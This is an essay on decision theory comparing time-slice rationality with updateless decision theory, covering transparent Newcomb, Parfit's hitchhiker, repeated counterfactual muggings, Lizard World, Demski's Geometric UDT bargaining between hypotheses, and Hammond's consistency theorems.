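Hedden's 2013 paper *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* examines the best argument that such losses show irrationality. The argument is that if the agent ought to accept the first deal and ought to accept the second, but ought not to accept both, it cannot avoid doing something wrong. Hedden denies that "ought" applies to the pair. He argues that a person's options must be things she can do and believes she controls, and that they must depend only on her present beliefs and desires. A hiker who seriously doubts that she can ford a swollen creek isn't irrational to look for another crossing, even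 if she could in fact ford it. Hedden concludes that a person's only options are the decisions she can make now. She can decide on a whole sequence of actions, and should do so if it is the best one and she believes she will carry it out. But if she reconsiders later, she should decide by the beliefs and preferences she has then.

Hedden also discusses a case in which sensible preferences lead to disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone one at a time. She goes to Hell if she eats infinitely many and to Heaven if she eats finitely many. Otherwise, she prefers more apple to less. No single slice makes the difference between eating finitely many and infinitely many, so each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way every time, she goes to Hell. Hedden finds nothing wrong with her preferences, so a predictable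 loss cannot by itself prove that the preferences behind it are irrational.

### Transparent Newcomb

DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to updateless decision theory, and his main test is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. Otherwise the large box stays empty. The agent sees that the large box contains the $1,000,000.

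Suppose Omega's prediction is correct with probability *q*, and that the agent takes the $1,000 if the large box is empty. Beforehand, a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is full is worth

1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) dollars,

and a policy of taking both boxes is worth

1,001,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q* dollars.

Leaving the small box is the better policy whenever *q* is above about 0.5003. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, that policy is worth $990,010 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $11,000. But once the agent can see the million, it gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by leaving the small one, however accurate Omega is. As with Alice's threat to Bob, the policy matters because it affects which branch the agent is likely to reach, and the agent has already reached one.

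In DiGiovanni's argument, the later self has the same values as the earlier one and is glad that the million is there. But it can't make the million's presence more likely, because that is already certain. He says that if the earlier self wanted the later one to take only one box, the earlier self is at fault for failing to bind it.

A defender of updatelessness can answer that the later self is choosing a policy for transparent Newcomb problems, and that leaving the small box is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that it makes the most money only according to a prior on which the contents of the boxes are uncertain. The later self knows what they contain, so calling this policy "best" for it assumes that it should choose by the prior, which is what the updateless side has to show.

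DiGiovanni asks why anyone should measure success from a perspective other than the agent's own. An updateless agent can raise the same objection against him, because it regards the prior as part of its own perspective. His argument needs the premise that Hedden's principles left out, that what an agent knows about its situation should settle how it ranks its actions. This premise is very natural, but updatelessness denies it, so the argument can't take it for granted.

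A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that someone could accept time-slice rationality and still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the large box is closed. This agent would use functional decision theory, which evaluates a choice as the output of a computation that the predictor has also modelled. The choice affects what the agent expects to find in the box while it is closed, but once it is open the agent already knows what is inside. The dispute about later selves is therefore separate from the one about causal and evidential decision theory.

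The philosopher William MacAskill gives a harsher case of the same kind. An agent sees two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, placed the bomb because it expected the agent to choose right. It would have placed no bomb if it had expected the agent to choose left, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under the prior, a policy of choosing left kills the agent with probability 10⁻²⁴, while a policy of choosing right almost certainly costs $100. Unless the agent values its life at more than about $10²⁶, an updateless agent takes the left box even though it can see the bomb. Defenders of this choice can fairly reply that an agent with this policy will almost never see a bomb. But the agent in the example has seen one, and it is hard to believe that it has any reason to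 set it off.

### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni thinks an earlier self cannot control a later one simply by forming an intention, because intending is different from binding. Binding makes the later self act in a certain way, or changes its situation so that it will want to. An intention leaves the later self free to decide again, and obliges it no more than one person's support for a social norm obliges other people. If the earlier self is sure that its successor will leave the small box because doing so is rational, that confidence depends on already having shown that it is rational for the successor.

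One objection is that people could hardly carry out any plan if intentions had no authority, since there is always some delay between forming an intention and acting on it. DiGiovanni answers that in most everyday cases nothing relevant changes during the delay, so the later self would make the same decision anyway. In other cases, the intention itself settles what the person will do, so the later self has nothing to decide. Neither is true in Transparent Newcomb, where the later self has learned what is in the boxes and still has a choice to make.

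People do nudge their later selves into things they would rather avoid. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty about telling it. In both cases the earlier choice changes how the later options feel. But DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine preparing himself so thoroughly for transparent Newcomb that he would feel worse about taking both boxes than about taking one, especially if the boxes held what he ultimately cares about instead of money.

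This is a psychological claim, and people may differ. Someone who cannot bring herself to break a resolution has bound herself, and DiGiovanni agrees that an earlier self who can do this ought to. He thinks updateless decision theory isn't needed to justify it, because making the resolution is the best action available to the earlier self. He worries more about people who overestimate their resolve. They may give up real benefits to keep a "commitment" they could have broken, when the predictor was never likely to reward it.

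### Paying the driver

The distinction between intending and binding also bears on the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who will die in the desert unless a selfish driver gives him a lift. The driver is an excellent judge of people and will take the hitchhiker to the city only if he expects the hitchhiker to withdraw, say, $1,000 there and pay him. Once they arrive, the driver cannot enforce payment. An agent that decides by its current beliefs would keep the money once it was safely in the city. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert.

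Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that in the desert he would willingly set up an expensive device to force himself to pay, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't. He asks why he shouldn't skip the device and "just, you know, pay in the city".

DiGiovanni answers with a different case. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't burn it, since you are already safe and burning the money would not make you safer. From the time-slice perspective, your later self is in the same position as your mother. Unlike Carlsmith's bomb, an intention formed in the desert does not change what is best for the person in the city.

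The comparison shows that caring about the hitchhiker's survival is not enough to give someone a reason to pay. But it leaves out the driver's prediction of what the hitchhiker would do, which matters to Carlsmith. The mother's willingness to burn money played no part in the rescue. If the driver had offered the lift only because he expected *her* to burn $5, she would face the same kind of problem as the hitchhiker, and people who think the hitchhiker should pay would probably think she should burn the money. DiGiovanni would still say that she knows her child is safe. The example therefore illustrates his view vividly but gives those who disagree little new reason to accept it.

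### Whether a decision theory recommends itself

Wei Dai objects that sophisticated choice lacks self-endorsement, because before the coin toss a sophisticated agent would rewrite itself to pay Omega if it could. This objection does not depend on what anyone intends.

Philosophers have studied a similar property called self-recommendation. Skyrms discussed it in 1982, as did Christopher Meacham in 2010, who proposed a theory close to updatelessness in which people act as they would have bound themselves to act. Pettigrew (2023) gives the fullest treatment in *On choosing how to choose*, where he asks what a decision theory recommends when the options are themselves decision theories. The agent does not know which problem it will face, so it evaluates each theory by the expected utility of the choices it would make under that theory. A theory is self-recommending if it is permissible by its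 own standard, and self-undermining if it is not.

Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory, meaning one that judges its own use irrational, can be correct. If it were correct, that verdict would be correct too, but he thinks it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always gives the right verdicts. Showing that a theory is not self-undermining proves much less. A theory that permits every option is not self-undermining, and neither is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. If a problem might come up in which every option is worth nothing, no theory can guarantee more than nothing, so maximin permits its own use.

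Pettigrew prefers this test to arguments from predictable losses because those arguments depend on particular sequences of choices, and a theory that does badly in one sequence may make up for it elsewhere. A lecture handout from the University of Oxford (2025) describes a very cautious agent that declines every even chance of winning 2 or losing 1. Someone can exploit its caution in one sequence of decisions, but in another it does well enough by its own standards that it still prefers its own way of choosing overall. The mugging is likewise only one problem an agent might face. Pettigrew also notes that his test can involve a single decision, so a time-slice theorist can't dismiss it as another complaint about how two selves' choices combine.

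Savage's standard expected utility theory passes this test. It picks an option with the highest expected utility in each problem, so no rival theory has higher expected utility across all of them. Pettigrew found that a leading theory for people who dislike risk fails, and so do nearly all the theories for people whose probabilities are imprecise. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) later softened the second result, finding that popular rules for imprecise probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, though they often require the agent to adopt a strategy that agrees with expected utility theory.

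These results do not settle the mugging. Pettigrew's set-up assumes that a theory brings the agent only the utility of the options it selects, and that those options do not affect the state of the world. The mugging violates the first assumption, because Omega rewards an agent for what it would have done in a branch that never occurs. An updateful agent fails the test if it applies it before the toss, when it rates a paying procedure $450 above its own, but passes if it applies it after seeing heads.

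Predictors also weaken Pettigrew's argument for the test. His reason for thinking that nobody could go wrong by using a correct theory is persuasive when the theory affects the world only through the choices people make by using it, but the hitchhiker's driver responds to the theory itself. Keeping the money could be the right choice in the city even though being the kind of person who would keep it is fatal in the desert. DiGiovanni holds a view of this kind, treating time-slice rationality as a standard of success and saying that people can succeed by that standard without believing in it. In Hedden's more ordinary example of the same gap, an inflated view of our talents can keep us happy and motivated, but this doesn't make it irrational to see them accurately.

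Dai's observation still points to a practical problem for an agent that would pay to get rid of its own decision procedure, whether or not the procedure is rational. Showing that the procedure is also irrational would require an argument that a theory of rational choice must be useful to have. The work on self-recommendation assumes this for cases like the hitchhiker's.

### Rational, worth building, or likely to arise

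Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, complains that people treat three questions as one: whether updatelessness is rational, whether to build updateless agents, and whether agents will become updateless. A time-slice theorist can answer no to the first and yes to the other two.

Someone building an agent before Omega tosses the coin can consider the payoffs on both heads and tails. If paying is the better policy by the builder's beliefs, the builder has a reason to make an agent that pays, even if that agent will have no reason of its own to pay on heads. Whether agents will become updateless by themselves depends on whether they can rewrite themselves, whether they foresee such problems, and what they already know by then. The self-modification argument bears most directly on whether agents will change and whether builders should make them updateless from the start. It bears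 on rationality only if a rational agent must never have a reason to change itself.

Everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person the driver will pick up, so the remaining disagreement can seem to be about the word "rational". DiGiovanni himself accepts that it may be reasonable to convince yourself of updatelessness beforehand. Hedden goes further and says that it is irrational for someone to fail to decide on the best sequence of actions if she correctly believes that she will carry out whatever she decides.

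But the concession covers only cases where an earlier self had both a reason and the ability to bind the later one. DiGiovanni complains that people also use updatelessness to defend views in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, where no earlier self existed to make the commitment. He makes the same complaint about commitments from before one knew any logic. In Nesov's original mugging, the agent hears of the game only after the coin toss, so a time-slice theorist will tell it to keep its $100 unless an earlier, more general commitment already controls what it does.

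## The case for letting the prior change so that the agent can learn

Demski disagrees with Hedden and DiGiovanni about later selves, but he also doubts that an agent should keep one prior forever. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he writes that people who see no appeal in updateless decision theory are missing something, and he favours judging an agent by its whole policy. But he thinks an agent that always judges policies by its initial beliefs may never act on what it has learned about the world. His work grew out of open-minded updatelessness, which Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and SMK proposed in 2023. According to LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the aim is to let an agent's probabilities change somewhat without having it update on everything it sees.

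### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, by Demski, begins with a version of the counterfactual mugging that repeats every week. Omega tells the agent that the coin has landed on the losing side and asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using last week's toss. It plans to return every week forever. If the coin had landed on the winning side, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 every week, as long as its simulation of the losing agent paid that week.

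As in Nesov's version, paying in any given week is worth $4,950 under the prior. Demski assumes that the agent values every dollar equally but discounts future weeks, which keeps the total finite. If a dollar next week is worth δ dollars today, a policy is worth $4,950 × Σ δᵗ, summed over the weeks *t* in which the agent pays. Each extra week of paying increases the sum, so an updateless agent pays for as long as Omega keeps coming.

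By the hundredth week, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch that never happened. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by this point. He asks anyone who would still pay happily to imagine that Omega used a binary digit of pi instead of a coin toss.

The case looks different if Omega tosses a new coin each week. Over a hundred weeks, an agent that pays can expect to gain $495,000, and nearly every possible run of tosses leaves it far ahead, whereas with a single toss the luck never evens out.

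The example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* did not persuade some commenters. One thought it was much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another saw nothing wrong with paying every week. They have a point, because the agent learns nothing relevant after the first week, so its behaviour is hard to describe as a failure to learn. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition, and he now thinks a different example supports the argument better.

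### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance that it will be in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. They make an exception for their own offer, which is a kind of counterfactual mugging. The agent turns out to be on Earth, where Omega offers the original game with its $1,000 prize.

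On Earth, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $450 before the toss. The prior gives Earth and the lizards' world 50 per cent each, so the policy is worth 0.5 × $450 = $225 overall. A policy of refusing earns the lizards' reward *L* in the other world, so it is worth 0.5 × *L*. The updateless agent therefore refuses whenever *L* is above $450. It would still refuse after fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it never lowers the 50 per cent probability it gave to the lizards' world.

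If the prior probability of Lizard World is λ, the agent refuses when *L* is above 450(1 − λ)/λ dollars. At one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $450 million. An agent can therefore ignore improbable worlds if the rewards in them are modest, but not if its prior allows the rewards to grow as fast as the probabilities shrink.

The lizards have the same effect as Omega's counterpart, who rewards agents that refuse, but they are more troubling because the agent has conclusive evidence that it is not where the lizards are.

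Demski uses the example to question what people mean by saying that an updateless agent "solves" the counterfactual mugging. They usually assume that the agent's prior consists of the probabilities in the problem description. A real agent would have come into existence some time earlier, learned about the world, and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it was facing Omega. Even then, it would pay only if nothing else in its prior led it to refuse. Writers often add that Omega has played such games on Earth for years and has never made a mistake. Demski gives this detail more importance than it usually receives, because it helps to explain how an agent could have come to hold the beliefs assumed in the problem.

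An agent that has to learn what world it is in needs a broad prior, because conditioning can't give any probability to a possibility that started with none. A standard idealised example is Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Many of these worlds will contain something like the lizards. An updateful agent stops caring about each of these worlds once its evidence rules that world out, whereas an updateless agent continues to give them all their original weight. As in Dai's urn, an updateless agent can learn normally when its choice in one branch doesn't affect the others, but this condition may rarely hold when the prior is broad.

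For every world with lizards who reward refusing, there may be another with anti-lizards who reward paying, but these incentives would have to cancel almost exactly to protect the agent. If the prior gives 50 per cent to Earth, 30 per cent to lizards and 20 per cent to anti-lizards who offer the same reward, the agent refuses Omega when 0.1 × *L* is above $225. This raises the reward that the lizards must offer from $450 to $2,250, which is still little protection. When a commenter suggested that the incentives might cancel, Demski admitted he had overstated the problem. He now says that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably find itself in many situations where other possible worlds influence it more than what it knows about its own.

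Another commenter asks why this is a special problem for updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian might also avoid apples for life because it gives a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating them. Demski replies that evidence can lower an updateful agent's probability for such a god, a preference for simple hypotheses may make the god improbable from the start, and people can correct the agent's estimates of how well its actions will turn out. Evidence and correction don't help an updateless agent, because neither reduces the prior weight of Lizard World.

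Simplicity may not help much either, since the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds, so a description of them need not single out Earth. If utilities are bounded, spreading the rewards over so many worlds should leave little for any one choice on Earth. But Demski notes that the lizards could avoid this by rewarding only those who refuse every mugging in every other world.

His reply is more convincing for Lizard World than for a god who acts only after death. An updateful agent can stop worrying about Lizard World just by noticing that it is on Earth. But nothing that happens during life may count as evidence against such a god, so an updateful agent could be stuck with the rule about apples, just as an updateless one could.

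### Two conditions for learning

Demski states two conditions an agent might have to meet to count as learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ conditioned on the first *n* observations the agent actually makes.

*Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is a time *t*ₙ after which all of the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

*Eventual Learning*: at each time *t*, the agent follows the policy that is best under P_f(t), where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without limit.

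An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning can be updateless about recent events and updateful about old ones. Suppose it acts on P₀ during its first year and on its year-old beliefs after that, so that *f*(*t*) = *t* − 52 with *t* in weeks. If Omega asks for $100 every week over a single toss from week 1, the agent pays for 52 weeks and then stops, because its year-old beliefs now include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent never stops paying, because the latest toss is always too recent to be included. In Lizard World, the agent starts to act on beliefs that rule out the lizards after a year on Earth, and from then on it pays Omega when a new toss goes against it.

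The condition leaves open how fast *f*(*t*) must grow. With *f*(*t*) = *t* the agent is fully updateful, and with a lag of a thousand years it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary updateless agent. Demski has a fairly slow rate in mind, so that an agent facing muggings on independent coins would learn to pay.

Learning-UDT is more demanding. For every *n*, it requires the agent's decisions to be best under Pₙ from some time onwards. The requirement for *n* = 0, the original prior, makes the agent updateless apart from its early behaviour. No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in the repeated mugging on one coin, because paying is best under P₀ and refusing is best once the agent has conditioned on the toss. An agent can still satisfy Eventual Learning there if at some point it stops paying for the sake of the other branch.

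Any agent that meets Learning-UDT also meets Eventual Learning. Demski adds that an updateless agent that meets Eventual Learning will meet Learning-UDT as well, but this needs a further assumption, since an agent's first and latest beliefs can agree about a choice when its beliefs in between do not. Imagine three equally likely worlds in which some action has these effects:

- +3 in a world that the agent's first observation rules out;
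- −2 in a world that its second observation rules out;
- +1 in the actual world.

The effects add up to +2 under P₀, −1 under P₁ and +1 under P₂. If the choice comes up every week, an agent that always takes the action is updateless and satisfies Eventual Learning, but it never does what is best under P₁.

Demski doesn't fully endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad. He leaves open whether an ordinary updateless agent with a suitably rich prior could satisfy Learning-UDT and still pay in muggings on independent coins.

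### The objection from consistency

Demski's imaginary Interlocutor objects that an agent that updates, however slowly, is not dynamically consistent. The agent with year-old beliefs is an example. In week 10 it still judges everything by P₀, under which each payment after week 52 is worth $4,950, so it would pay a lot of money to stop its later self from adopting newer beliefs. Slow learning only delays the conflict between the two selves, and the earlier self has a year to try to prevent the change.

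Weinstein's economics paper *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2012) considers a decision-maker who violates Bayes' rule by forming a new model when the old one fails a statistical test. If he does this only rarely, he is approximately dynamically consistent, and a bookmaker can make only a small guaranteed profit from him. But even a rare change of beliefs can cause a large loss, as judged by the original prior. In the repeated mugging, for example, a single change of mind about one coin stops every later payment.

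Demski's own theorems on tiling have since weakened his reply that updateless agents might rewrite themselves too. He supported his other reply, about agents with broad priors, by arguing that if he could see that updateless decision theory has a problem with learning, other rational agents could too. But under the broad prior, the lizards' rewards are worth having and refusing Omega is no mistake, so the agent needs some standard besides its prior to see a problem.

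The alternative is to keep the decision theory and restrict the prior, limiting how much distant branches can depend on what the agent does in this one. The Interlocutor replies that unless reality has the same limit, this amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski concedes that Lizard Worlds are possible. He compares the restriction to the assumption, made in studying trial-and-error learning, that no single mistake is fatal. Nobody believes the world is free of deadly traps, but an agent can't safely explore if any experiment might kill it. He also suspects that some limit may arise without being imposed, because an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many connections between branches at a time.

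One commenter thought that any such compromise still leaves the agent with a stark choice. If it updates on a fact, it loses the strategic benefits of ignoring that fact, and if it doesn't, it may stay entrenched in its prior forever. Demski replied that an agent could pay Omega on some occasions and not on others, getting some of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any branch. The commenter answered that the agent would face the same stark choice on each occasion. Both can be right, since Demski is talking about a series of decisions and the commenter about a single one.

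### Which prior is correct

The Interlocutor thinks that updateless agents give up money in their own branch only when they have a good reason. Demski accepts this "if you trust the prior", but says that the reasons a prior supplies may not be good ones. Someone writing a decision problem can stipulate that the coin is fair and that the agent knows it, but a real agent has no such guarantee.

He asks the Interlocutor to imagine that humans have worked out the correct human utility function, know how to build an updateless AI that maximises it, and only need to choose the AI's prior. The Interlocutor says they should use exactly their own prior. With a broader prior, the AI would make sacrifices for worlds they don't believe in, and with a better-informed one, it might turn down bargains they would endorse. But nobody can write down the human prior exactly, so the AI will have to estimate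 it.

Suppose people have narrowed the choice of prior down to two candidates, A and B. They can't tell which one represents their beliefs, but the AI will be able to. The right one is in fact A, and B is so bad that even an updateless AI that gives the two equal weight would cause a catastrophe, according to A. The Interlocutor agrees that the AI should update on which candidate is right. Demski says that this already concedes his view, because people are in the same position as the AI. They are still working out which prior they endorse, and should revise the one they use as they learn more.

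Demski's "correct" prior can differ from the most accurate one. Once a coin has landed heads, the most accurate belief is that it landed heads, and an agent that had always believed this would never pay Omega. Demski would call a toss fair if he could naturally see it as part of a sequence in which each side comes up about half the time, with no other pattern that he could exploit. This test may work for coins, but it is much less clear how to apply it to lizards. In *Coherent Care*, he counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of updatelessness. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's current beliefs and desires, and causal decision theory adds only some causal information. For an updateless agent, someone must also specify what the prior should contain, including which mathematical truths. He suggests that an agent might keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise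 both.

The commenter cousin_it doubted that the AI example required any updating of this kind. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will show which is which. An ordinary updateless agent does the calculation and opens the envelope with the $100, or opens neither if it has no time, without changing its prior.

Demski answered with an example about values. People value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and a powerful AI can discover which within three seconds of being switched on. It can then fill the universe with one or the other. Filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI's choice of policy depends on whether these values concern only the actual world:

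| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, cousin_it is right, and the updateless AI finds out what people value and makes it. But suppose that people who value puppies also want puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. The AI makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

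Demski calls values of this second kind "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a researcher who goes by Diffractor. Someone's values can depend on a world that isn't real because there can be facts in one world about what would have happened in another, for instance if someone runs a detailed simulation of it. Mathematics also contains descriptions of both worlds. People already have values like these if they care about the patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system of cells on a grid, whether or not anyone ever runs it. Demski therefore doesn't want to rule such values out by giving them a probability of zero.

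### Bargaining between hypotheses

The 2024 essay also contains a rough idea for a solution, which Demski credits to Diffractor and Scott Garrabrant. Instead of adding up utilities across the branches, the agent could act as if the branches had struck a bargain. Suppose it has $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same toss, and each payment brings $10,000 in the winning branch. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches:

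| Payments | Wealth in winning branch | Wealth in losing branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas one that added the two columns would pay all five times. This result depends on assuming that each branch gets $0 if there is no bargain. If each branch could insist on keeping its $500, the losing branch would never agree to pay, because the winning branch has nothing to offer in return.

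Demski developed the idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the fallback is π_b, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises the product

Π [E(*U* | Hᵢ, π) − E(*U* | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Each factor is the gain in expected utility over the fallback if Hᵢ is true. This is the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed for people dividing the benefits of an agreement. The agent must consider only policies for which no factor is negative, since otherwise, as a commenter noted, two large losses would multiply into a large positive number.

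Suppose an agent can divide a resource between two hypotheses. If a share *s* goes to the first, the gains over the fallback are *a* = 9*s* for the first and *b* = 1 − *s* for the second, so *a*/9 + *b* = 1. An agent that gives the hypotheses equal weight and adds up the gains chooses (9, 0), which leaves the second with nothing. Geometric UDT instead maximizes the product of the gains, 9*s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half, so it chooses (4.5, 0.5).

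This choice also maximizes a weighted sum with weights 0.1 and 0.9, since 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* equals 0.9 at every point on the line. More generally, one can derive a prior under which the policy that Geometric UDT selects is best. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior that the agent started with. In this example, every division on the line is equally good under the fair prior, so the even split is only one of the best choices.

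Maximizing the product also limits how much enormous predicted rewards can increase a hypothesis's share of the resource. If the resource could yield 9 million units of utility under the first hypothesis instead of 9, maximizing the sum would still give that hypothesis the whole resource, and maximizing the product would still give it half.

The honest prior doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the fallback, because an updateful agent gives a hypothesis more control as its probability rises. Demski suggests that this agent could follow evidential decision theory or use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. In another version of the formula, he also raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability. If the first hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.8, it gets 80 per cent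 of the resource, and the gains are (7.2, 0.2).

These powers make the result depend less on how the agent divides up its prior. Suppose the agent splits the second hypothesis into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail and benefit equally from the remaining share. Without the powers, the product becomes proportional to *s*(1 − *s*)², and the first hypothesis's share falls from a half to a third, even though only the description of its rival has changed. With the powers, the first hypothesis still gets a half if the original hypotheses were equally likely and the new ones have a probability of one quarter each.

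### What the bargain protects

In the example with puppies and rainbows, the updateful fallback is to make whatever people value. Even when both worlds count, this gives a value of 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Devoting more of either world to rainbows would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis below 90, so the AI can't do it. Its expected value is 95 instead of 100, but it no longer ignores what people want.

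A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was the right answer. If both worlds count equally under both hypotheses, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if equal weights on puppies and rainbows are the best description of what people want. If the weights instead express uncertainty about people's true values, he says Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they are. That claim is too strong, because if people value rainbows, always making rainbows gives 200 and Geometric UDT only 100. The method guarantees only that the agent gets at least as much as the updateful policy would under each hypothesis. This protects against getting nothing, but an agent that fully trusted its honest prior would not choose that protection.

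A version of the Interlocutor's objection applies here too. An agent that has adopted the fair prior can keep to a single policy like any other updateless agent, but an agent that judges by its honest prior has no reason to adopt the fair one. With equal weights in the earlier example, it expects 4.5 from (9, 0) and 2.5 from (4.5, 0.5), so it would rewrite itself to go back to using the sum. Geometric UDT therefore depends on the earlier argument that people are unsure which prior they ought to endorse.

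Lizard World is a harder case for Geometric UDT than one might expect. If the hypotheses are Earth and Lizard World, a policy of paying Omega gains $450 on Earth but forfeits the lizards' reward, which the fallback earns because it is updateful. The Lizard World hypothesis would be worse off, so the agent still refuses Omega. The method would help if the lizards rewarded something else, such as burning one's savings on Earth. A plain updateless agent might do that, but Geometric UDT never leaves the Earth hypothesis worse off than an updateful agent would.

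Whether the agent pays in the ordinary mugging depends on how it divides up its prior. If one hypothesis covers both sides of the coin, the agent pays because paying gains $450 on average. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses because paying can only lose money under the hypothesis where Omega asks for it. In *Coherent Care*, Demski describes the division as the agent's moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what it might care about. The agent is fully updateless if it has a single hypothesis and fully updateful if the division is fine enough. An agent may refuse Omega if it cares only about the real world and treats the way the coin lands as part of what it cares about. Demski says he has not completely worked out this picture.

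Geometric UDT does badly when two hypotheses have opposite utilities. Suppose a change of policy would gain 5 under each of two hypotheses and 0 under two others, whose utilities are exact opposites. The product of the gains is 5 × 5 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the agent has no reason to make the change, even though it raises utility under two hypotheses and lowers it under none. Any change that did affect the opposed pair would lower utility under one of them. Raising the gains to the powers of their probabilities doesn't help, since zero to any positive power is still zero. Demski acknowledges the problem and thinks someone can probably improve the method.

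He expects it to be common if the hypotheses come from machine learning, because they may then cover a very wide range of utility functions. If every utility function has an exact opposite in that range, no policy can improve on the fallback for some hypotheses without harming others, so the agent behaves updatefully. This is awkward for a theory meant to make broad priors safe. Demski suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but someone would have to decide beforehand which parts of a broad prior the agent can safely ignore.

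## Does consistency over time require a single prior?

Geometric UDT derives its "fair" prior from a policy that the agent's hypotheses have already agreed on, so an agent might not need a single prior to be consistent over time. It might instead keep a set of priors and choose its policy using all of them. Economists have studied such agents since the 1980s, and some well-known theorems seem to show that they must be inconsistent.

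### What the theorems assume

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved the most influential of these theorems. He considers a rule that marks at least one option as acceptable at every choice point in a decision tree. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he explains the three main conditions he places on it:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could draw with the given outcomes, even if the agent will never meet it.
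- *Consistency in continuation subtrees.* If we cut the tree at some point and treat the part ahead as a separate problem, the rule recommends the same actions there as it did in the whole tree.
- *Consequentialism.* If two trees let the agent achieve the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the acceptable results are the same in both, even if the trees have different shapes.

Most later writers use "consequentialism" for something closer to Hammond's condition on subtrees, namely that a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on branches that did not occur. From here on, the word has that sense.

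Behaviour meets Hammond's three conditions if and only if it maximises a complete ranking of lotteries that obeys the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which of them is better. If the behaviour also meets a continuity condition, so that small changes in the odds never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, it maximises expected utility.

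So far the tree has supplied the probabilities. Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* adds forks at which nature reveals a fact whose probability nobody has specified. He also assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which fact is true, and that it doesn't matter whether a lottery takes place before or after nature reveals the fact. The agent must then act as if it gave each possibility a single probability above zero and revised these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Hammond thinks this shows that critics of Bayesian rationality must explain how their alternatives would handle sequences of decisions, though he doesn't claim that it really justifies Bayesian rationality.

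Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, start from Savage's axioms instead. They keep the requirements that the agent can rank all its options, that its ranking of prizes doesn't depend on which event occurs, and that its view of which event is likelier doesn't depend on the size of the prize. They drop Savage's sure-thing principle, which tells an agent comparing two options to ignore the cases in which both give the same result. They assume dynamic consistency and consequentialism in its place, and conclude that the agent's beliefs must form a single probability distribution that it updates by conditioning.

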